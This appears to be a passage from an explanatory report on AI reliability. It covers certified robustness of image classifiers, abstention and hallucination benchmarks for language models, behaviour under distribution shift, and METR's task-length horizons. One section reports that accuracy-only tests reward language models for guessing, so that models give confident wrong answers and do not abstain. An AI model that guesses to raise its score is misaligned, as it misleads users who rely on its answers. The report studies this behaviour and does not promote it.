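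| Images | Permitted change, as a share of the brightness range | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Interval bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 30% | 98.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 79.2% | 65.1% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% | 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4% | 40.1% | 28.2% | 19.8% |

Tripling the permitted change on MNIST lowers certified accuracy by less than five percentage points, while quadrupling it on CIFAR-10 lowers it by 29. How much accuracy is lost by widening the guarantee thus depends heavily on the task. Better training has helped a lot with small changes to photographs but hardly at all with the larger change to CIFAR-10. SortNet, a specially designed network, does better on that larger change, with a certified accuracy of 40.4%.

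Making a network provable also lowers its ordinary accuracy. For the 3.1% change on CIFAR-10, the teacher was right on 73.6% of unaltered images, 20 percentage points more than the certified network. It also withstood a strong set of attacks on 42.0% of images, compared with 36.7% for the certified network. But for the teacher, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

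Randomised smoothing gives a weaker, statistical certificate. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. If the winning label has a probability of at least *p* on noisy copies, it stays the winner for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25, a *p* of 84% gives a radius of about 0.25, and a *p* of 98% gives about 0.51. The method estimates a lower limit for *p* from 10,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error, and abstains if the limit is below one half.

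The radius limits the total change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 2 can switch four values from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.036 each.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2. Doubling the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet, with little loss of accuracy at small radii.

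Other researchers get certificates without sampling by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant K, which bounds how sharply its output can respond to its input. If a two-way classifier labels an image by whether its score is above or below zero, and the score is 0.8, then with K = 1 no change smaller than 0.8 can alter the label. This distance is the certified radius. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on K for the whole network, so ten layers with a constant of 2 give a bound of 1,024, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.8 to less than 0.001. Designers therefore try to keep every layer's constant at 1.

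This restriction long kept such networks small, mostly at 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a more efficient way to train them and reports networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 improved by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind, and it was still rising as the networks grew.

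## Experiments on language models that may decline to answer

A chatbot that declines doubtful questions answers fewer questions (lower coverage) but makes errors on a smaller share of those it answers (lower selective risk). Testers can measure both by asking it thousands of factual questions. In these experiments, they measure certainty by the average-case error rate on one set of questions.

### How the AA-Omniscience test works

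In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind from their company, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The models have no web search or other tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

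A separate model grades the replies. One question requires the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than required, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it doesn't know the figure, that counts as an abstention. Correct answers score +1, incorrect answers −1, and partially correct answers and abstentions 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests.

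Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of the total.

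The hallucination rate also differs from selective risk. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low hallucination rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, so more than half of the answers it gave were false.

### Coverage and selective risk of current models

The published scores are enough to calculate both quantities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. If partial answers count as unanswered, coverage is 91% and selective risk is 12/91, or about 13%. If instead the 9% were all partial answers and a user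 counted them as errors, coverage would be 100% and selective risk would be 21%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon abstains far more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and an accuracy ten points below the 58% of its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon is therefore right on 48% of the questions and wrong on 4% of the rest, or about 2% of the total. The article gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. Opus 5.5's accuracy A must then satisfy A − 0.48 = 0.5 × (1 − A), so A is about 65%.

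| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 91% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 63% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Fable answers more questions than Opus and gets a smaller share of them wrong, even though its hallucination rate is higher. It has fewer questions that it can't answer correctly, but it guesses at more than half of those instead of abstaining.

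Fable and the two Gemini models are harder to rank, because the ones that answer more also err more. The net score gives errors and right answers equal weight, and by that measure Fable wins easily. If errors count three times as much as right answers, all three models score between 42 and 44. If they count nine times as much, Fable scores −29 and Argon about 30. These figures assume that the models' answers would stay the same, though a model told of the heavier penalty might abstain more often.

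The three models' scores are also single points on three separate risk–coverage curves, and the models differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer. To match Argon's record, Fable would have to withhold 41 of every 91 answers, including ten of its 12 wrong ones. Withholding 41 at random would remove about five of the wrong ones. Whether Fable could match Argon depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which none of these scores measures.

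Artificial Analysis tested Fable at three levels of effort, which control how much computation it uses. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the share of wrong answers fell from 13% to 12%. These results don't trace a trade-off between certainty and coverage, because extra effort can change the model's answers as well as how confident it must be to give them.

### Progress since November 2025

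Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in the first round, in November 2025, with 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable's 67 is not directly comparable with these scores because it comes from a new set of 3,000 questions introduced in October 2026. For the new set, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that no longer distinguished the models, removed 600 that it had made public, added new ones and corrected others.

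Scores from September 2026 on the old questions give a fairer comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63%, a net score of 43 and a hallucination rate of 51%. These figures imply a coverage of about 82% and a selective risk of 23%. Claude 4.1 Opus had answered about 67% of the questions and got 46% of those answers wrong. In ten months, the best models came to answer more questions with half the error rate.

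Most of Astra's advantage over Claude 4.1 Opus comes from greater knowledge. Their hallucination rates, the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer, are almost the same, at about half. Argon improved on both knowledge and hallucination rate. On the old questions, it answered 50% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, which gives a selective risk of about 13% at 58% coverage.

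Two other factors are too small to explain the rise. Newer models have more recent training data, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. These models may also have memorised the 600 public questions. Even if Astra memorised all of them, it must have answered about 59% of the other 5,400 correctly, compared with 36% of the full set for Claude 4.1 Opus.

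The new questions are harder for most models, so they don't explain Fable's high score. But Argon's score rose from 42 to 46 when the questions changed, and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. Some of its answers previously marked wrong may have been reasonable replies to ambiguous or faulty questions. The new version also uses a different grading model. When a model errs on only 2% of questions, a few dozen mistakes in the answer key can greatly change its measured error rate.

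### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, which scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so abstaining never improves the expected score. Jackson and colleagues credit this diagnosis to a 2025 paper co-written by Adam Kalai, who also worked on the theorem about calibrated models and rare facts. That paper attributes the persistence of hallucination to tests that reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training.

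The choice of score can greatly affect how models compare. On the old questions, Astra led Argon by 13 points in accuracy but by only one in net score. Astra gave about 24 more answers per hundred questions, which added about 13 right answers and 11 wrong ones, close to the even split expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

A natural remedy is to reward abstention in training as well as in tests. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TruthRL, which trains a model by trial and error with a score of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They gave abstentions a score *r* of 0.5, 0 or −0.5. By Chow's rule, a model that maximised its score would then answer when it was at least 75%, 50% or 25% likely to be right, respectively.

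They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage differed by less than five percentage points across the three values of *r*. For example, Qwen3-8B answered 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions in TriviaQA. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage fell from 46% with the largest reward for abstaining to 38% with the smallest, when it should have risen.

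A better score can rank finished models more sensibly without giving developers good control over how often a model answers. One explanation, which Zhang and colleagues cite, is that the training signal fades as a model's replies become more uniform. Their own results come from models much smaller than Fable or Astra, and larger models may respond differently.

### Risk–coverage curves for a single model

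Developers can control coverage directly by letting the model answer every question and then keeping only the answers that meet a confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues used several confidence scores. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Another comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

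The table gives four points on the risk–coverage curve for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, obtained with a probe. It also shows the effect of first training the model to answer more accurately, with no reward for abstaining.

| Coverage | Selective risk before accuracy training | Selective risk after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| 77% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 79% | 18.7% | 14.8% |

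Each column shows the trade-off within one model. After accuracy training, lowering selective risk from 14.8% to 3.1% means cutting coverage from 79% to 46%. As the threshold falls, the added answers become less reliable. About one in seven of the answers added between 46% and 60% coverage is wrong, compared with about two in five of those added between 60% and 77%. Training lowered the whole curve, which changed how much coverage must be given up for a given reduction in risk but did not remove the trade-off.

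How much coverage a model must give up to make fewer errors also depends on the questions. On Natural Questions, a widely used question set, the same trained model got 19% of its answers wrong even when it answered only 17% of the questions. On PopQA, it got 24% of its answers wrong when it answered 19% of the questions, and 46% wrong when it answered 41%.

At equal coverage, one method of abstaining can have a lower selective risk than another because it gets more answers right or because it chooses better which ones to withhold. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, and it withholds 30 answers, 24 of which are wrong. Of the 70 answers it gives, 16 are wrong, or 23%. If training also corrects five of those errors, 11 of the 70 are wrong, or 16%.

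Zhang and colleagues used this division to find out what TruthRL does. The original models would have got 84% of the questions that TruthRL models declined wrong. Semantic entropy did equally well without any training to abstain, since 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. The figure was only 59% for a cruder score based on the probability the model assigned to its own words. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the best thresholds came from better answers.

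Accuracy training followed by a probe largely removed that advantage as well. At the same coverage, its selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The combined method was about five points better on Qwen3-8B but slightly worse on the other two models.

### When the confidence signal fails

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification, in which a model picks an answer and then judges whether it is correct. The probability the model gives to "True" is its confidence. Phalod compared this with the average likelihood of the words in the chosen answer, which needs no second step.

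The tests used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which requires knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to bring out common misconceptions. The table shows the error rate of Qwen-7B, a small open model, at three levels of coverage.

| Questions | Confidence signal | All answered | 80% answered | 50% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average likelihood | 39.8% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
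| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 39.8% | 27.1% | 12.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Average likelihood | 47.1% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 47.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model gives the same answers with both methods, but the curve for average likelihood is almost flat, while the curve for self-verification drops steeply. To keep its error rate at or below 10%, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions using average likelihood and 46% using self-verification. Self-verification helped much less on TruthfulQA, where coverage at the same 10% limit was only 0.3%.

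With TinyLlama, a still smaller model, self-verification made results worse. On TruthfulQA, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, whereas chance would give 50%. Withholding the least confident answers therefore tended to remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The error rate averaged about 81% over all levels of coverage, compared with 73.5% when the model answered everything. Reversing the model's verdicts would have ranked the answers better, but finding this out would have required a test with known answers.

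DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about as large as Qwen-7B, yet its self-verification was slightly worse than chance on both sets of questions, so size alone does not explain the failures. The wording of the request also mattered. On TruthfulQA, a smaller Qwen model ranked a right answer above a wrong one 62% of the time when the request was framed as an audit and 55% of the time with the default wording.

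Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is unsound but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. The experiment cannot establish this because the two sets of questions differ in many other ways. The summed likelihood of an answer's words, which also needs no second step, often performed better than self-verification on TruthfulQA. For Qwen-7B, it gave an error rate of 25.7% at 50% coverage. However, choosing answers by summed likelihood can change the answers as well as their ranking, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

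### Deciding before answering

A model can also decide whether to attempt a question before working out an answer, which saves computation if it passes the question to a stronger system. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose whether to solve a problem or delegate it. They let each model try every problem five times to see which ones it could solve. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

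Training a model to recognise its limits can change those limits. When Yang and colleagues trained models to imitate examples that contained only the right choice, "solve" or "delegate", the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for right choices, left average performance intact. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each trained model before marking its choices, since a choice that was right for the original model might be wrong for the trained one.

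A model can also attempt the right number of problems but pick the wrong ones. After imitating explanations from a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% of the full set, but only 79.0% of its choices to attempt or delegate were right. It attempted about 11% of the problems without being able to solve them and delegated about 10% that it could have solved. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its choices would have been right. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of its choices were right.

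## Experiments with shifted data

These results describe how models perform on one fixed set of questions. To see how they perform on other inputs, researchers change the inputs by a known amount and again measure errors, abstentions and the width of predicted ranges.

### Prediction ranges under graded shift

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that predict a range for an unknown quantity, using seven engineering datasets. The target was for 95% of the ranges to contain the true value. For most datasets they chose a variable that engineers often have to go beyond, such as the age of concrete, the speed of a ship or the outdoor temperature at a power plant, and used it to create three levels of shift. For the power plant, these were:

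- No shift: the training and test data both come from the coolest 75% of hours.
- Soft shift: both sets cover the full range of temperatures, but the test hours are mostly hot.
- Hard shift: the methods train on the coolest 75% of hours and make predictions for the hottest 25%.

In two datasets, the hard shift mainly changes how the output depends on the inputs. In one, jet engines develop a new kind of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor goes through its first winter.

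The table shows average results for six methods. The hit rate is the share of predicted ranges that contain the true value, called conformal coverage for conformal methods. Width is a percentage of the full spread of true values. A Gaussian process widens its ranges as inputs move away from the training data, and a deep ensemble widens them when the predictions of its five neural networks differ. NGBoost combines many decision trees.

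| Method | Hit rate, no shift | Hit rate, soft shift | Hit rate, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, answered inputs only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

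Without a shift, every conformal method had a hit rate of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under hard shift, no method that always answers averaged more than 75%, and the highest hit rates came from the widest ranges. On the ship data, one version of the Gaussian process caught every true value, but its ranges were twice as wide as the full spread of those values, too wide to be useful to an engineer.

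Methods based on decision trees fail on inputs beyond the training range because a tree gives them the same prediction as the nearest input inside it. In one dataset, used to predict how much heating a building needs, the training buildings had glazing ratios of up to 25%. For a ratio of 40%, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as for 25%, but the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' ranges contained the true value for only 2% to 4% of these buildings. Making the methods conformal didn't help, because their predictions were good for the held-out buildings used to measure the errors.

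Results on familiar data also did not reliably predict which settings would work under hard shift. The Gaussian process has a setting called the kernel, which controls how quickly its ranges widen. Choosing the kernel that did best on familiar data cut the conformal version's hit rate from 100% to 54% on ships, but raised it from 25% to 72% on heating. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on familiar data predicted improvements under soft shift but had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

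Weighted conformal prediction kept its hit rate high mainly by abstaining. On the five datasets where the hard shift left no overlap with the training data, it declined 98% of inputs, as it should in theory. It answered about 3% of the questions about old concrete, and a third of the ranges it gave were wrong. It can also abstain often when the data do overlap, as it did under soft shift for 76% of inputs about yachts, where the effective sample size was only seven. Giving the method exact weights instead of estimated ones made it abstain slightly more often, so it abstained because it had too little data, not because the weights were poorly estimated.

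The air-quality sensor is harder to protect because its winter readings mostly stayed within the range of earlier ones, even though their relation to the true level of carbon monoxide had changed. From December to March, the Gaussian process's monthly hit rate was between 69% and 74%, compared with at least 93% on held-out hours from before December. Tests before the winter did not indicate that the hit rate would drop.

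A guarantee can also fail when no one has deliberately shifted the data. Split conformal prediction's hit rate on new jet engines fell from 96% to 90% when Lawal and colleagues calibrated it on held-out readings from the same engines the model had trained on. Familiar engines are easier to predict, so the errors on the held-out readings were smaller than those on new engines.

### Certified thresholds on new tasks

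In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news story. Much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, they used labelled examples to certify, with 90% confidence, that a confidence threshold would keep selective risk to at most 10% on similar inputs. They then tested the threshold in nine changed settings, with three training runs for each of two models.

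Coverage fell from 51% on familiar tasks to 33% in the changed settings for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 93% to 60% for one with 4 billion. Even so, selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in four of 27 tests for the smaller model and six of 27 for the larger. How the system measured confidence made a big difference. With the same certification procedure and examples, the smaller model exceeded the limit in 15 tests when the system used a threshold on the top option's probability, and in five when it used a score that also considered the runner-up's probability and the number of options.

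With a stricter limit of 5%, the main system stayed within it in every test, but only because it abstained on almost every changed input. There were too few labelled examples to certify a useful threshold.

In some settings, high confidence did not reliably mean that an answer was correct. The smaller model sorted only 18% of bank customers' messages into the right category out of 77. On these messages and a set of financial tweets, even among the 5% of answers it was most confident in, 30% to 60% were wrong, so the only safe policy was to abstain on nearly everything. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, which made every possible answer wrong. Both models still answered about 60% of these questions on average.

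Monitoring a stream of inputs can help the system detect a shift and switch to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge exam questions, this cut the share of simulated streams that broke the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. The larger model assigned high confidence to wrong answers too often for the stricter threshold to solve the problem.

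### Removing evidence from a video

A shift can also leave a system with less information about each question. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 frames from each video, then only six.

| Frames | Error rate, all answers | Median stated confidence | Coverage at threshold 0.71 | Selective risk at threshold 0.71 |
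|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 0.9 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 0.9 | 53.7% | 9.3% |

When the model lost two-thirds of the frames, its average stated confidence fell by about three percentage points and its accuracy by about four, so confidence followed accuracy fairly closely. The threshold kept selective risk at about 9% by withholding more answers, as it should. Ortiz concludes from the unchanged median that the model's confidence does not reflect how much evidence it has, but these results count against that conclusion. Many frames were probably redundant, as Ortiz acknowledges.

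One of Ortiz's examples supports this more favourable reading. The model was asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. It answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when given the full set of frames. With six frames it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, so a threshold of 0.71 would have withheld that answer.

A separate test further supports Ortiz's conclusion. Confidence in this test was the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter. When the six frames came only from the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. A threshold on this measure would therefore respond too little to the missing evidence.

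Selective risk stayed at 9% overall, but the results differed by type of question. On questions about causes or the order of events, the model answered less often with six frames, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. On questions that only required a description, it still answered 81 out of 100, and its errors rose from six to 11. These numbers are small enough that the rise could be due to chance.

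### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

Abstention can lower the average error rate while making a system less accurate for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in image and text classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

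Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients belong to this group, and that a confidence threshold withholds 240 answers.

| Patients | Right and wrong before | Error rate before | Right and wrong after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 40 and 60 | 60% | 10 and 40 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 810 and 90 | 10% | 700 and 10 | 1.4% |
| All | 850 and 150 | 15% | 710 and 50 | 6.6% |

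The threshold cuts the overall error rate by more than half but raises it in the group with the most errors. When there is no tube, the classifier predicts with high confidence that there is no fluid. Its correct predictions in this group have lower confidence, so the threshold removes a larger share of them than of the wrong ones.

Jones and colleagues analyse this effect using each answer's margin, which is its confidence if the answer is right and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, this raises accuracy when the group starts above 50% and lowers it when the group starts below 50%. For example, if the standard deviation is 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96% for a group with an average margin of 1, and reduces it from 31%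 to 18% for a group with an average margin of −0.5.

The effect of abstaining on the worst-performing group varied by task. On photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Accuracy rose in every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20.

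As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before they were allowed to abstain. Abstaining then improved accuracy in each group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group, which Salem and colleagues later tested on language models, can limit each group's error rate. But if a model's most confident answers for a group are its least accurate, the only safe threshold may be one that makes it abstain on the whole group.

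### New hospitals and regions

The best-known collection of real-world shifts is *WILDS*, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), whose ten datasets cover shifts between hospitals, regions, cameras and users. In one, a classifier that identifies land use in satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, even though it had trained on both regions. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which shifts caused large drops in performance, so *WILDS* does not show how common such drops are. They also found shifts that did little harm, such as changes of location for a system that recognises objects on roads.

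Another dataset contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which stain and scan tissue differently. The task is to detect tumours. Networks that learn only from this dataset's images are still much less accurate at new hospitals than at those they were trained on. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.6% at the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

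Much of the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals comes from stain colour. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) measures how often a classifier scores a randomly chosen tumour image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This rate was 0.998 at familiar hospitals and 0.754 at a new one. Converting every image to the same stain colours raised the rate at the new hospital to 0.984.

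### Does broader training help?

Training on a wider range of images can also close most of the gap. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used features from a network already trained on about 40 million tissue images. The table compares this approach with networks trained from scratch. The familiar images come from a separate tumour dataset, so the two accuracy columns are not directly comparable.

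| Method | Accuracy, familiar images | Accuracy, new hospital | Ranking score, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 75.1% | 54.8% | 0.651 |
| U-Net (an image network) trained from scratch | 85.9% | 81.7% | 0.893 |
| Pretrained features, small neural network | 87.7% | 81.1% | 0.956 |
| Pretrained features, standard Gaussian process | 90.5% | 84.8% | 0.994 |
| Pretrained features, improved Gaussian process | 92.1% | 97.3% | 0.992 |

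The improved method was the most accurate on both familiar and new images, which counts against a simple trade-off between certainty (here, an average error rate) and breadth (the range of hospitals where a system works well). Pretraining alone was not enough. The standard Gaussian process ranked images from the new hospital just as well as the improved version did, but it missed 30% of the tumours because its probabilities were badly calibrated there, while the improved version missed 3%.

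*PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) evaluates eight pretrained networks by training a simple classifier on each one's features, using images from one hospital, and testing it on images from another. Averaged across all 20 pairings of the five hospitals, the networks' ranking scores ranged from 0.885 to 0.996. CLIP, a general network that had not specialised in tissue images, scored lowest, so relevant training seems to matter more than variety alone. However, the networks also differ in size and training method, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of broader data.

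*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar inputs and their accuracy on new ones. In the language-model experiment, training on 300 labelled bank messages raised the smaller model's accuracy on such messages from 18.2% to 46.8% without lowering its accuracy on the original tasks. But when Saeed and colleagues tried to certify a threshold for these messages after further training, no threshold met the 10% limit, so the system still abstained on all of them.

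More data from the original source helps only when the new task is similar enough. In Koyun's hospital tests, adding labelled images from the training hospital improved calibration at the new one in 150 of 160 cases. Koyun also moved classifiers between tasks with different definitions, for example from finding tumours in lymph nodes to telling two kinds of polyp apart. Their ranking scores on the new tasks were close to 0.5, which is chance level, and adding labels from the original task made calibration worse in 28 of 32 cases.

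## Measurements of reliability on longer tasks

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, whereas a classifier answers in one. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In these measurements, certainty corresponds to an average-case success rate on METR's own set of tasks and breadth to task length, though it is debatable whether length measures breadth at all.

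### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which an agent using that model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

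The early 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. Each agent tries every task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to that agent's successes and failures.

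A March 2026 note by METR gives the mathematics. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the agent's probability of success *p* satisfies

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)<sup>β</sup>

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. Rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.8. For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/β, or 1.25, gives 0.177, so the 80% horizon is 240 × 0.177, or about 42 minutes.

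| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 240 minutes |
| 80% | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 46 seconds |

A user who wants 99% success instead of 80% must either give this agent tasks that are 55 times shorter or wait for a better agent. If β stays the same, doubling *h* doubles every figure in the table, so a 99% success rate on 42-minute tasks would require a 50% horizon of about 220 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, reaching 220 hours would take about two years.

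### Results for recent models

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March note, from which its 80% horizon works out at about 70 minutes. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | METR first reported it | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
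| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 0.59 |

Every model in the table becomes less reliable as tasks get longer, at a rate that can be measured. Newer models are more reliable at any given length in this range. On a 70-minute task, the fitted curves put the chance of success at 56% for o3, 63% for GPT-5 and 80% for Opus 4.6.

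Part of the jump from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 comes from a change in the test, because METR measured the first two models on an older set of 170 tasks. On the newer set, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes. Such changes can't explain the long-term growth, because on the newer set alone the 50% horizon rose from under four minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

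The trend is less clear at very high success rates. β is lower for the newer models, so their curves are flatter, and the curves for o3 and Opus 4.6 cross at a success rate of about 97%. Above that rate, the formula gives the older model longer horizons, with 99% horizons of 35 seconds for o3, 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. There are good reasons not to read these figures as showing that models have become less dependable on the easiest work.

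### Where the measurements give out

METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. A claim of 99% success requires about 300 trials without an error. These would have to be on different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task are a poor substitute, and METR has 228 tasks across all lengths. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the scoring program wrongly rejected good work on 2% of tasks, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

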